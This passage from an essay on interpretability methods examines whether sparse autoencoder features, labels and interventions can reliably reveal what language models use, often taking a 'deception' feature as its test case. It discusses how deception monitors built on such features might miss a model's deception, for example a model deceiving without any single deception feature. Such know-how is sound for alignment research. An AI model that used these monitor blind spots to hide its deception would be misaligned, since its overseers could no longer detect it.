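In the largest Pythia model, the interpretability scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the scrambled-word control scored near chance. The random networks did worse in the smaller models. SAEs also reconstructed the activations of random networks about as well as those of trained ones by several measures. A high interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that an entry reflects anything the network learned.

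One reason may be that language is already sparse, since most words and topics are absent from most sentences. Suppose the numbers that enter a layer are a sum of a few directions $\mathbf{f}_j$ with strengths $a_j$. Multiplying them by any matrix **W**, including a random one, gives

$$\mathbf{W}\sum_j a_j\mathbf{f}_j = \sum_j a_j(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{f}_j)$$

The directions change, but the strengths don't, so most of them are still zero. An SAE can then find the text's sparse structure even if the network has only scrambled the text. Real layers also contain steps other than simple multiplication. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found signs that random layers can even make their input sparser, but they leave open which effect explains the Pythia results.

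Their study also contains the best evidence that SAEs pick up more than this. For each entry, they measured how widely its activity was spread across different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is token i's share of the entry's total activity. An entry that is active only on "make" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on "make", "makes", "making" and "made" has an entropy of 2. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the entries there responded to something more abstract than particular words. In the random networks it generally stayed lower and did not rise in this way.

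High entropy alone doesn't show learning, because the scrambled-word control had it too. Its entries were active on many different words, with no pattern the descriptions could capture. An entry is better evidence of learning if it is active on many different words and a description still predicts when it is active. Heap and colleagues call their entropy analysis preliminary and do not conclude that SAEs fail on trained models.

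Other comparisons came out better for SAEs. Heap and colleagues note that in 2023 Bricken and others found clearly higher interpretability scores for a trained one-layer language model than for a random one. In 2024 Karvonen and others found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the data. If so, the data would give an SAE less sparse structure to find in a random chess model, and chess would be a fairer test of what the network has learned.

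### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the network, to see how much its training contributes. They first made artificial activations from known features, so they could count how many an SAE found. Each activation had 100 dimensions and was a sum of about 20 features out of 3,200. They matched the SAEs to these numbers, with 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active at a time, although nobody knows the corresponding numbers for a real model.

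In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four SAE designs achieved an explained variance of about 0.71, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect copy. Three of them found only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all among the most common. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries for each activation, found 43%. When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while another design, BatchTopK, found only 3.

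These results show that SAEs can recover real features and that the choice of training method greatly affects how many they find. But in the realistic version, all four designs copied activations equally well, so a researcher with only that score could not have told which one had found five times as many features. The artificial features were also independent of one another, and Korznikov and colleagues expect a more realistic test to be harder.

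On Gemma-2-2B, where nobody knows the true features, they compared normal SAEs with versions that had some random parts. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values and only the rest of the SAE learned. In another, the encoder's directions stayed random, so chance largely determined which passages activated each entry. In a third, the "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could move, but only while their cosine similarity to their starting values stayed at 0.8 or above. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two that are perpendicular.)

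The soft-frozen version came close to normal SAEs on every test. In one comparison it explained 0.79 of the variance, against 0.85 for the normal SAE, and in another it scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90. It also did about as well when researchers used SAE entries to edit the model's factual answers. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

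However, the soft-frozen SAE is only loosely a random baseline, because it still had plenty of room to learn. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can turn by about 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The SAE's good scores could therefore come from real features that it found only approximately.

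The versions with fully random parts are a better test, and normal SAEs beat them more clearly. Explained variance was 0.58 with a random decoder and 0.60 with a random encoder, against 0.85 for the normal SAE. Only about 30% of the entries with a random encoder had interpretability scores above 0.7. But on a test of how well the single best entry could identify a concept, such as a text's language or topic, a random decoder scored 0.70, the same as normal training, and a random encoder scored 0.65. With more than 70,000 entries to choose from, one is likely to match almost any concept fairly well. This is also a problem for a researcher who searches a dictionary for its best deception entry.

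### Different features from different seeds

An SAE's training starts from random weights, which a computer generates from a number called the seed. If an SAE discovers a model's own parts, two SAEs that differ only in their seeds should find mostly the same ones. This is like Regnault's test of whether thermometers of the same type agree. Disagreement would count against the claim that the features are the model's own, but agreement would not show that they are, since both SAEs share all the method's assumptions.

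Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose titled "Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features". *Case Study*, an online assessment of SAE features by the standards of several sciences, also concludes that most of a dictionary overlaps little between SAEs trained with different random seeds, although common and strongly active features recur more reliably. Some researchers have informally reported much better agreement, with an average similarity above 0.95 between matching entries, so the overlap probably depends on the model and the SAE.

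Korznikov and colleagues observed that the loss's initial rapid fall slows early in training, while the decoder's directions are still close to their random starting values. They suspect, but have not confirmed, that an SAE can reconstruct activations well after only small adjustments to a large random dictionary. If they are right, this could explain why different seeds produce different features, since the dictionary entries never move far from their starting values.

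A defender could instead say that the model has millions of features and each SAE finds a different sample of them, so both dictionaries could be correct but incomplete. This explanation can be tested, because two samples from the same collection should overlap more as the dictionaries grow. It also fits the fact that common features recur most. But until it passes such a test, a researcher who finds a deception entry with only one seed has little reason to think the entry belongs to the model rather than to the SAE's training run.

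### Labels that cannot fail

Even if an entry belongs to the model, its label can be wrong. If a researcher labels an entry "references to coffee" because the 15 passages that most activate it all mention coffee, those passages cannot also confirm the label. They would fit equally well if the entry responded to something else they have in common, so the likelihood ratio between the two readings is 1. *Case Study* calls this kind of confirmation circular and says an independent method should predict the concept before anyone looks at the activations.

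Ronge and colleagues found such mistakes in publicly available SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which have about 32,000 entries for each of the model's 32 layers. One entry in layer 29 was labelled "references to coffee", but it was active on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When they suppressed it, the model wrote about a casket instead. An entry labelled "Morocco" was also active on "morsel" and "morals", and one for exposure to hazards or influential experiences was active on a photographer's exposure settings.

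Test passages would probably not have caught the coffee mistake. Suppose "coff" belongs to "coffee" in 48 of the 50 passages that activate the entry and to "coffin" in the other two, and the 50 random passages mention neither coffee nor coffins. Someone who trusts the label will predict 98 of the 100 passages correctly. To tell the two readings apart, the researcher should use passages about coffins and passages that mention espresso but never contain "coff". If the entry responds only to "coff", predictions based on the label will be wrong for all of these passages. *Case Study* notes that researchers rarely test entries on such near misses.

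Precise labels can be misleading too. Ronge and colleagues found five coffee-related entries in layer 18, with labels such as "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance". For each entry, they chose ten terms that should suit its label better than the other four labels. Only two of the five sets activated the matching entry most, compared with an average of one by random matching. An entry for drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active on "cup of poison".

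The study does not show how common such failures are, because Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand and used one model and one family of SAEs. They also found entries whose labels held up, including one for regret and mourning and another for phrases like "would have". Another coffee entry, in layer 18, was active on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese. A network that merely scrambles its input would be unlikely to produce this, since the written Japanese word for coffee looks nothing like the English one. The model must have learned the connection, though it could have done so without a separate part for coffee.

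A wrong label is evidence against a content claim but does not refute the unit claim. The "coff" entry may well be one of the model's own parts, since a language model has to track which word pieces have appeared in its input. But if someone had labelled it "deception" on equally thin evidence, a deception monitor built on it would be useless even if the unit claim were true.

### The strong feature hypothesis

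Better SAEs and labels might fix many of these problems. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts they could fix all of them, because much SAE research relies on what he calls the strong feature hypothesis. It says that everything a network represents is a direction in activation space, and that each of these directions stands for a single concept people can understand. If that were true, a large enough dictionary would completely describe the network, and developers could check a model for dangerous features by going through its entries.

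Smith accepts that networks represent many things as directions. His first objection is that the world doesn't divide neatly into simple concepts. For example, it is unclear whether "dog" is one concept or a combination of all the breeds, and therefore which entries a complete dictionary should have. A larger dictionary may even describe the network less accurately. If a network represents three colours and three shapes separately, six entries describe it well, but an SAE with more room may learn nine, one for each combination, such as red circle or blue square. In the extreme case, an SAE could have one entry for every activation in its training data, which would reproduce those activations perfectly and sparsely without explaining anything.

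He also argues, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system can know something without representing it anywhere in particular. Suppose a chess program chooses one move over another because it has searched many moves ahead and found that the first leads to better positions. The reason for this choice comes from the search as a whole and need not be stored in any part of the program. An internal picture of the board wouldn't change this, since the program would still have to work out the best move. At some point a system must do the right thing without looking up what to do. A language model might deceive people in this way, with no deception feature for an SAE to find.

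Smith grants that few researchers would defend such a strong hypothesis if it were spelled out, but he thinks their plans depend on it. Going through a list of features to check that a model is safe makes sense only if every danger would appear on the list. He acknowledges that his objection has much less force against researchers who want to find some worrying features, because they don't need the list to be complete.

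Others have asked what evidence could count against the hypothesis. If researchers find a direction that makes no sense to them, they can say the model has concepts people don't understand. If they find something that is not a direction, they can widen the definition of a feature. Smith answers that a structure should count against the hypothesis if it clearly has a function in the network but doesn't fit the original definition. He thinks researchers have already found features that need more than one dimension.

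The best reply draws on the history of SAEs. The superposition hypothesis came first, and it implied that a method like the SAE should find directions that people could interpret. Researchers then tried the method on language models and found such directions. Smith counts this as real support for the weaker claim that many features are directions. The support would be stronger if SAEs had not also found interpretable entries in random networks.

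### Whether the entries are the model's own parts

Some researchers avoid the unit claim and treat SAEs as a convenient way to summarise activations. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the model uses a giraffe entry, as long as people can learn something useful from it. Smith himself thinks SAEs are valuable for exploring a model. But the claim that SAEs are useful also needs evidence, and Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies in which SAEs did poorly on practical tasks.

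Giving up the unit claim also makes it harder to monitor deception reliably. The forum post that gave the Wikipedia example describes a hypothetical model that plays the strategy games Civilization and Risk. An SAE trained on those games finds a "strategic deception" entry, but the model's deception comes from a more general feature for power dynamics, and the deceptive moves in these games just happen to lie in one direction. A monitor that used the entry would work well on the games but could miss deception elsewhere. If researchers knew which features the model used, they could build a monitor more likely to work in new situations.

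For a typical dictionary entry, the unit claim remains unproven. Good reconstructions and high interpretability scores are nearly as likely if the claim is false, and many entries do not reappear when the SAE is trained with a different seed. The evidence is stronger for an entry that recurs across seeds, does not appear in random networks and has a label that holds up on near misses. Yet the giraffe entry could pass all three tests, because any SAE with enough entries might find it, a random network would not draw giraffes, and the label would be correct.

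The same post proposes a test that the giraffe entry might fail. A person is given five real SAE features and five made-up ones with similar properties, and must tell them apart using the model itself, without the text on which researchers trained the SAE. This is possible in small artificial networks built to show superposition, because the weights visibly line up with the features. The post cites early signs that language models also react unusually to changes along SAE directions, but says these reactions probably would not distinguish SAE features from an arbitrary division of the same activations. In the drawing network, researchers could settle whether the giraffe entry matches the network's own features by changing furriness while keeping the other forty-nine properties fixed. The network would draw a furrier giraffe, which no one would have reason to expect from a dictionary with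 a single entry for giraffes.

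## Interventions: changing an internal state and watching the output

In an intervention, researchers change a model's internal state partway through its computation and let the later layers continue from there. Making the drawing network's giraffe furrier is one example. Training a probe or an SAE, by contrast, leaves the model's computation unchanged. Interventions are the most direct test of the use claim because the output depends on what the later layers do with the change.

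### Deleting, replacing and adding

Researchers run the model on a prompt up to a chosen layer, edit the activation there, run the remaining layers, and compare the output with that of an unedited run. The common methods differ only in how they edit the activation.

Ablation deletes something, such as a neuron, a whole component or a direction. To delete a direction **v** of length 1, researchers subtract the activation's score along it:

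$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{a})\,\mathbf{v}$$

In the earlier two-neuron example, the activation (5, 10) scores 11 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting 11 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (−1.6, 1.2), which scores 0. Researchers can also edit the model's weights so that no layer can write anything along the direction.

Activation patching replaces an internal state with the one the model computed for another prompt. For example, researchers might run a model on an honest prompt and a deceptive one, then copy an activation from the deceptive run into the honest run. They can also copy only the score along one direction. If the honest run's activation is (5, 10) and the deceptive run's is (10, −5), which scores 2, patching the direction changes the honest run's activation to (−0.4, 2.8), which also scores 2.

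Steering adds a multiple of a direction:

$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} + \alpha\mathbf{v}$$

If α is 5, (5, 10) becomes (8, 14) and its score rises from 11 to 16. Researchers choose α, and the model may never reach the new score by itself.

Deleting a direction and adding it support different conclusions. If deleting the deception direction stops a model from lying and does no other damage, the model needed the direction for those lies. If adding the direction makes the model lie, the direction is enough to cause lying, but the model's ordinary lies might come about in another way. Joshi and colleagues point out that researchers often patch a component, see the behaviour change and call the component "the mechanism", although other pathways might produce the same behaviour. Deletion can also miss a pathway that the model normally uses, because the model will still lie if a second pathway is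 enough on its own.

### Testing a whole algorithm

Causal abstraction extends patching from single features to an account of how a model does a task. Suppose a model can add three numbers. One researcher thinks it adds the first two and then the third, while another thinks it starts with the last two. Both algorithms give the right answer to every sum, so the researchers cannot choose between them by looking at the model's ordinary answers.

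Swapping part of an activation between runs can distinguish between two accounts of how a model adds three numbers. Suppose a researcher thinks the model adds the first two numbers first, and her colleague thinks it adds the last two first. She runs the model on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 7. She picks the part of the activation that she thinks holds the intermediate result, copies it from the second run into the first and reads the model's answer. On her account, this replaces the first sum's 3 with 9, so the model should answer 9 + 3 = 12. On her colleague's account, the copied value is 12, so the model should answer 1 + 12 = 13. She repeats this for many pairs of sums. The share of swaps on which the model and the algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. If it reaches 100%, researchers often conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

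*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general procedure than swapping sets of neurons. Researchers translate the activation into new coordinates with a reversible function called an alignment map, swap some of the coordinates and translate the result back. Most studies allow only linear maps, such as rotations.

After an intervention, the model's remaining layers produce the output, so the researcher's labels can't change it. If the model answers 6 after the swap, no choice of label will turn that into 12. But the researcher still decides which changes count as a fair test of her claim, and she can choose them in a way that guarantees the result, so interventions can still be circular, as other methods can.

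### An intervention that counts only when the prediction comes true

Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, illustrate the problem with a dialogue between Omar and Sofia. Omar has measured two normally distributed quantities, A and B, each with mean 0. A has a variance of 1, B has a variance of 2, and their covariance, which measures how they vary together, is 1. Two causal models fit these numbers. A could cause B, with B equal to A plus random noise of variance 1, or B could cause A, with A equal to half of B plus random noise of variance 1/2. In the second model, A's variance is 2/4 + 1/2 = 1 and the covariance is 2/2 = 1, as in the first.

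Sofia is sure that A causes B. To prove it, she asks Omar to set B to 5. If she is right, A will vary around 0 as before. If B causes A, A's average will rise to 2.5.

Omar does something, but B is not always 5, so Sofia reasonably asks him to try again. The next time, B is always 5 but A is always 1. Sofia tells him he intervened on A as well, when he should have changed only B. On his third attempt, B is always 5 and A varies as it did originally. Sofia announces that her prediction has come true.

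Sofia predicted that B would be 5 and A's distribution would stay the same. Her prediction could not have failed, because she accepted an action as "setting B to 5" only if it had exactly that result. If B had caused A, changing B alone would have moved A's average to 2.5, and she would have told Omar that he had disturbed A again. He could have satisfied her only by also acting on A to cancel B's effect.

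### Four reasonable rules that lead back to the circle

Sofia apparently needs a better rule for deciding which actions count as which interventions. An action here is something Omar does in the world, and an intervention is an operation in her causal model. Any sensible rule would count an action as setting B to 5 only if B is then 5. Jørgensen and colleagues list four further properties, D1 to D4, that also seem reasonable:

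- **D1.** If an action has exactly the result that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- **D2.** An action does not count as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
- **D3.** Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions someone has listed.
- **D4.** If an action creates a dependence between variables that the model's causal diagram rules out, it does not count as an intervention.

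They prove that, for any action that changes the measurements, a rule with all four properties gives the same verdict as Sofia's. Omar's second attempt, in which B was always 5 and A was always 1, shows why. Suppose such a rule counts the attempt as setting B to 5. Sofia's model also allows an intervention that sets A to 1 and B to 5 together, and it predicts that this intervention would produce exactly what Omar saw. By D1, the attempt counts as that joint intervention, and by D3 this holds even though nobody had mentioned it. But the model predicts different results for the two interventions, so by D2 the attempt cannot count as both. It therefore does not count as setting B to 5 and cannot refute Sofia.

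The argument works in general. If the result of an action does not fit the model's diagram, then under D4 the action was not an intervention. If the result does fit, there is always some intervention, if necessary on every variable at once, for which the model predicts exactly that result. The action then counts as that intervention, not the one whose prediction failed. Every causal model that fits the original measurements, including the one in which B causes A, therefore passes every experiment.

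The only way to avoid this problem is to give up at least one of the four properties. If we give up D2, we can count any action that makes B equal 5 as setting B to 5, whatever else it does. Omar's second attempt would then refute Sofia's model, but it would do so even if A did cause B and Omar had simply been clumsy.

Another rule drops D1 and allows only interventions that cut a variable off from its usual causes. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate it with a simplified cholesterol example in which a heart disease score equals twice LDL cholesterol minus HDL cholesterol, plus noise. A model that includes only total cholesterol fits the data if each extra unit raises the score by 0.5. But raising LDL by one unit raises total cholesterol by one unit and the score by 2, instead of the predicted 0.5. Under Sofia's rule, a defender of the model could say that the action also changed how cholesterol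 affects the heart. The new rule does not allow that excuse, so the model fails.

A third possibility is to count only the simplest action that brings about the change. A study of how smoking affects the heart would then exclude participants who take up exercise to make up for the smoking. This requires a measure of simplicity independent of the model under test, and whether the model passes can depend on the measure. In one example, a person chooses among six positions, three on the left and three on the right, and a model predicts the average reward for each side. The model passes if the simplest way to go left is to pick one of the three left positions at random, but fails if it is to take the fewest steps, because the nearest left position carries a penalty.

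### Steering the deception feature

This problem applies to the deception feature, even though Jørgensen and colleagues treat neural networks as an exception. They do so because a network is built as a causal system with known connections, and it is clear what setting one of its neurons to 5 means. But the deception feature is not a neuron. When the researcher adds six times a certain vector at layer 20, she still needs a rule for when that action counts as "increasing deception and nothing else," which is an intervention on a variable in her account of the model.

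Suppose a researcher predicts that increasing deception will make a model lie fluently. She adds a "deception" direction to the model's activations at a strength of 2, nothing happens, and she concludes that she has not really increased deception. At 20 the model writes gibberish, and she concludes that she has also damaged its command of language. At 10 it insults the user, and she concludes that she has also increased hostility. At 6 it lies fluently, and she reports that she has intervened on deception and that the model uses the feature. Because she used her prediction to decide which strength changed deception alone, these results can't test that prediction.

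Steering a model with a vector for one concept can also change other behavior. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) cite a happiness vector that made a model comply with harmful requests, and a vector for awareness of gender bias that made its age bias worse. They also computed a vector for unsafe answers by subtracting average activations on safe responses from those on unsafe ones. They decomposed this vector with a sparse autoencoder and found that it included components related to refusing requests. A deception vector may also be a mixture, so two edits that raise the score on it equally could have quite different effects.

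The researcher needs a rule that she can apply before she sees the output. She could count only the simplest edit, meaning the shortest change that raises the score by a given amount, which is always a multiple of the direction. To raise the score of (5, 10) by 5, for example, she can add (3, 4), a change of length 5, whereas changing only the second neuron would take a change of length 6.25. She can then choose the layer and strength on prompts unrelated to lying, and commit to counting whatever the model outputs. If the model insults the user, that is evidence against her claim that she has found a direction for deception alone. Someone else might prefer the edit that stays closest to activations produced by real text, which could give a different result, so she has to say which measure she is using.

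### Many explanations that pass the same test

Even when researchers agree on what counts as an intervention, the results can fit too many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network was small enough to search exhaustively for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a computation.

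In one study, researchers deleted different combinations of neurons and connections from a neural network and kept all 85 reduced networks, or circuits, that still computed XOR perfectly. They then asked which logical operations, such as AND and OR, the neurons in each circuit could be carrying out. They found 45,543 consistent interpretations, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. One can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". Both algorithms passed the swapping test perfectly, and together they matched the network's neurons in 159 different ways. A researcher who had tested only one algorithm would have reported a perfect result and might have concluded that the network used that algorithm.

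The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had only one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had only one match in the search that started from algorithms. Training a network on more tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks, so a model that has to do many things might have fewer competing explanations. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may not have this problem, but argue that someone would need to show why.

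The choice is wider still if researchers allow any alignment map. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm. Roughly, if every input produces a different activation, the map can identify the input from the activation, calculate the algorithm's intermediate result and store it in one of the new coordinates. After a swap, the map's inverse can pick an activation that the later layers turn into the required output. The map then carries out the algorithm itself, much as a powerful probe can compute a concept itself.

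They tested this on a task called indirect object identification, where a model must complete a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom left, Tom gave the keys to" with the right name. Their flexible maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights. The maps also matched the algorithm to very small trained models that cannot do the task. With such maps, a perfect score is about equally likely whether or not the model uses the algorithm (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

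Restricting the maps to linear functions avoids this result, but it assumes that the network stores the algorithm's variables along directions. The test is still not circular, because a linear map can fail. But a failure could mean either that the network doesn't use the algorithm or that it stores the variables in a more complicated way. Sutter and colleagues also found that, as training went on, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. The complexity of the map may therefore be evidence about what the model has learned, but they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Until there is one, researchers can at least test the same kind of map on a random network and report how well it does.

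### Waking a pathway the model does not use

A patch can also produce an effect that has nothing to do with how the model normally works. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) explains how. Suppose a component has two neurons. The first is 1 on honest prompts and −1 on deceptive ones, but it has no effect on later layers. The second would strongly affect them if it changed, but it is 0 on every prompt. The component therefore doesn't contribute to any difference in how the model treats honest and deceptive prompts.

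The direction halfway between the two neurons is about (0.71, 0.71). The honest activation (1, 0) scores 0.71 along it, and the deceptive activation (−1, 0) scores −0.71. Patching the deceptive score into the honest run turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). The second neuron, which is never active in normal use, is now at −1, and the output changes. Patching the whole component instead would have produced (−1, 0) and left the output unchanged.

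Makelov and colleagues call the first neuron's direction disconnected and the second's dormant. The illusion also occurs in a real language model. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports their figures for indirect object identification. Patching one such direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the whole component increased it by 8%.

Researchers can test for the illusion by splitting the direction into its disconnected and dormant parts and patching each separately. In an illusion, neither part has any effect on its own, because the later layers ignore the disconnected part and the dormant part doesn't differ between prompts. This test is more informative than checking whether the edit is unusually large. In the example, the edit has a length of 1.41, while the honest and deceptive activations are 2 apart, so a size check wouldn't expose the illusion.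 Researchers also can't reject every direction that has more effect than its whole component, because a component can contain features that push the output in opposite directions and partly cancel out. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that the direction Makelov and colleagues considered genuine also had more effect than its whole component.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. One of their arguments, as Méloux and colleagues describe it, is that an explanation found this way still lets researchers predict and manipulate the model's behaviour. That is a good defence if the goal is only control, but it does not support the claim that the model uses the feature.

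The illusion also shows that the use claim is too weak. The claim requires only that the later layers' results change with the feature's value, and forcing an illusory direction to a new value does change them. But when the direction's score differs between two ordinary prompts, the difference has no effect on the output. The use claim should therefore say that the model's output depends on the differences in a feature that arise when nobody is editing the activations.

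### Features that predicted when a model would refuse

The best evidence comes from an effect that researchers did not use to find the feature. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Google's Gemma 2 models, which exist in a base version and a chat version with further training. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

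They then searched SAE dictionaries for the base model to find entries that were active on known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse. They ranked each entry by its worst result across the four categories, to avoid choosing one that worked only for, say, basketball players. The best "known" entry in the smaller model was active on "Michael Jordan", and the best "unknown" entry was active on "Michael Joordan". They also checked the entries on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the "unknown" entries were active more often on these titles.

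The chat model sometimes refuses to answer a question because it lacks the information. Ferrando and colleagues found the features without using these refusals, but they suspected that the same features influenced whether the chat model refused. If so, adding the "unknown" direction should cause more refusals, and adding the "known" direction or deleting the "unknown" one should cause fewer.

All three predictions held when Ferrando and colleagues asked the 2-billion-parameter chat model 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the "unknown" direction made it refuse almost every time, adding the "known" direction slightly reduced refusals, and editing the weights to remove the "unknown" direction greatly reduced them. In individual cases, adding the "unknown" direction made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player, and adding the "known" direction made it invent an answer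 about a player who does not exist. To check whether any large push makes the model refuse, Ferrando and colleagues also steered it with ten random SAE entries at the same layer and strength.

The deletion is better evidence of use than the addition of the "unknown" direction, though the addition's result looks the most impressive. The deletion removes something from the model's ordinary processing, whereas the added vectors were about twice as long as the activations and could have activated a dormant pathway. Ferrando and colleagues also found a plausible mechanism for the effect. The "unknown" direction reduces attention to the name in the later parts of the model that normally retrieve facts from it. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

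This evidence doesn't establish what the feature represents. For example, it could track unfamiliar strings of letters rather than the model's own lack of knowledge, and the model could still use it to determine whether to refuse.

### How far the use claim reaches

Researchers often describe their interventions in stronger terms than this. In the audit of 50 papers mentioned earlier, Joshi and colleagues placed both the methods and the wording of the claims on a ladder with three rungs: correlations, the effects of interventions, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. They found that 53.5% of the claims could be read as belonging on a higher rung than their method, or 47% if phrases like "the circuit" are only a naming convention. The average rate was highest in papers on circuit discovery, at 64%, and lowest in applied work, at 35%.

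These figures are rough because a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the main classifications, and seven models that repeated the exercise agreed only moderately. One can also question how Joshi and colleagues use the top rung. Researchers can run a model twice on the same prompt, once with a direction deleted, whereas doctors cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it. This makes it easier for researchers to say what would have happened in a particular case, although they still have to specify what stays fixed.

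The evidence on the entity features supports the modest claim that the smaller Gemma chat model's refusals to questions like these depend partly on a direction that marks unfamiliar names. It does not show that this direction controls other kinds of refusal, or that it is the only direction involved.

If adding a deception direction at high strength makes a model lie, that is weaker evidence that the model's own lying depends on the direction. A better experiment would start with a model that lies without any steering. Researchers would run it on the same question in a situation where it answers honestly, copy only the value along the deception direction from the honest run into the lying run, and see whether the lie disappears. They would also have to check that the patch had not activated a dormant pathway and that random directions do not have the same effect. If the lie disappeared only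 with the deception direction, they would have good evidence that the model's lying depends on it. But a different way of dividing the activations might also pass the same test, as happened 159 times in a network with six hidden neurons.

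## Tests on models whose internals are known in advance

Two different algorithms passed the same swapping test in the XOR network, and nobody could look up which one the network used. If someone else has built a network to work in a particular way, researchers can check a method's answer against the design. Running a method on many such networks is a form of what Franklin calls calibration. It measures the method's hit rate and false positive rate without assuming that an ordinary language model has, say, a deception feature.

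Knowledge of a network's internals is most certain when a person has written the network's program, and less certain when someone has only trained the network to behave in a particular way.

### Networks compiled from written programs

A compiler normally turns a program into instructions for a computer. *Tracr* (2023) presents one that turns a program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. If the program computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x", researchers know where the network holds that fraction, because the compiler put it there.

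Nobody trained these weights, so they may look quite different from those of a real model. *InterpBench* (2024) addresses this with 86 transformers trained to carry out known algorithms, 85 of them taken from Tracr programs. The training swaps parts of the activations between runs and adjusts the weights until the network answers as the algorithm would under the same swaps. Methods for finding circuits behaved similarly on these transformers and on naturally trained ones, which is some evidence that results carry over to real models. But because the networks were trained using swaps, a method that relies on swaps may do better on them than on a model trained only to predict text.

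### Synthetic activations with planted features

An SAE needs only activations, so researchers can test one without building a network, as Korznikov and colleagues did with their artificial features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger and more realistic version of that test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at a time. They arranged 10,880 of the features in trees, so that a feature could be active only if its parent was, much as a text about a poodle is also about a dog. Their SAEs had 4,096 entries, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer entries than the model has features.

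They then treated each entry as a detector for the planted feature it matched best. Precision, P, is the share of the entry's activations on which the feature really was present. Recall, R, is the share of the feature's appearances that the entry caught. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The best SAE design reached an F1 of about 0.88. Probes trained on the correct labels had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.968, for an F1 of 0.974. The activations therefore carried almost all the information, but the SAEs did not divide it up correctly. The probes had the advantage of labels, which someone looking for unknown features does not have.

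The matching pursuit design chooses its entries one at a time, each to account for what the earlier ones missed. It reconstructed the activations most accurately but was poor at finding the planted features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved while its match to the features got worse. On a language model, where nobody has a list of the true features, a researcher would have seen only the better reconstruction.

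### Known answers for the scores themselves

Researchers who compare SAEs on language models have to use indirect scores of quality, such as those in SAEBench, the standard collection. Chanin (2026) audited six of the SAEBench scores in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and concluded that two should not be used.

Both of these scores come from deleting SAE entries and measuring the effect on probes. Spurious correlation removal uses a probe trained on biased examples, such as texts in which all the doctors are men, so that the probe picks up gender as well as profession. The score measures how much of this bias disappears when researchers delete the entries most associated with gender. Targeted probe perturbation uses one probe for each of several professions and measures whether deleting the entries most important to one probe harms that probe more than the others.

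Chanin tested the scores on the synthetic activations, where he could include a perfect SAE whose entries were the planted features. At its standard setting, which deletes ten entries, spurious correlation removal ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When it deleted 500 entries, SAEs that matched the planted features better tended to score worse, with a rank correlation of −0.64. Targeted probe perturbation scores at the standard setting were almost unrelated to how well the SAEs matched the planted features (−0.03).

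The scores also failed on a real model, Gemma-2-2B. With 500 deletions, both fell as training went on, which would rank an untrained SAE above a trained one. The most reliable score used probes for the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected, but even it had trouble distinguishing similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design from three seeds each, and on many of the scores a different variant scored best for each seed. A paper that reports one training run per variant could therefore present a lucky seed as a better method.

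Language-model data cannot fully validate the scores that passed. Two of the six, including the one based on written descriptions of entries, could not be tested on synthetic activations, because the features planted in them have no meaning to describe.

### A language task worked out by hand

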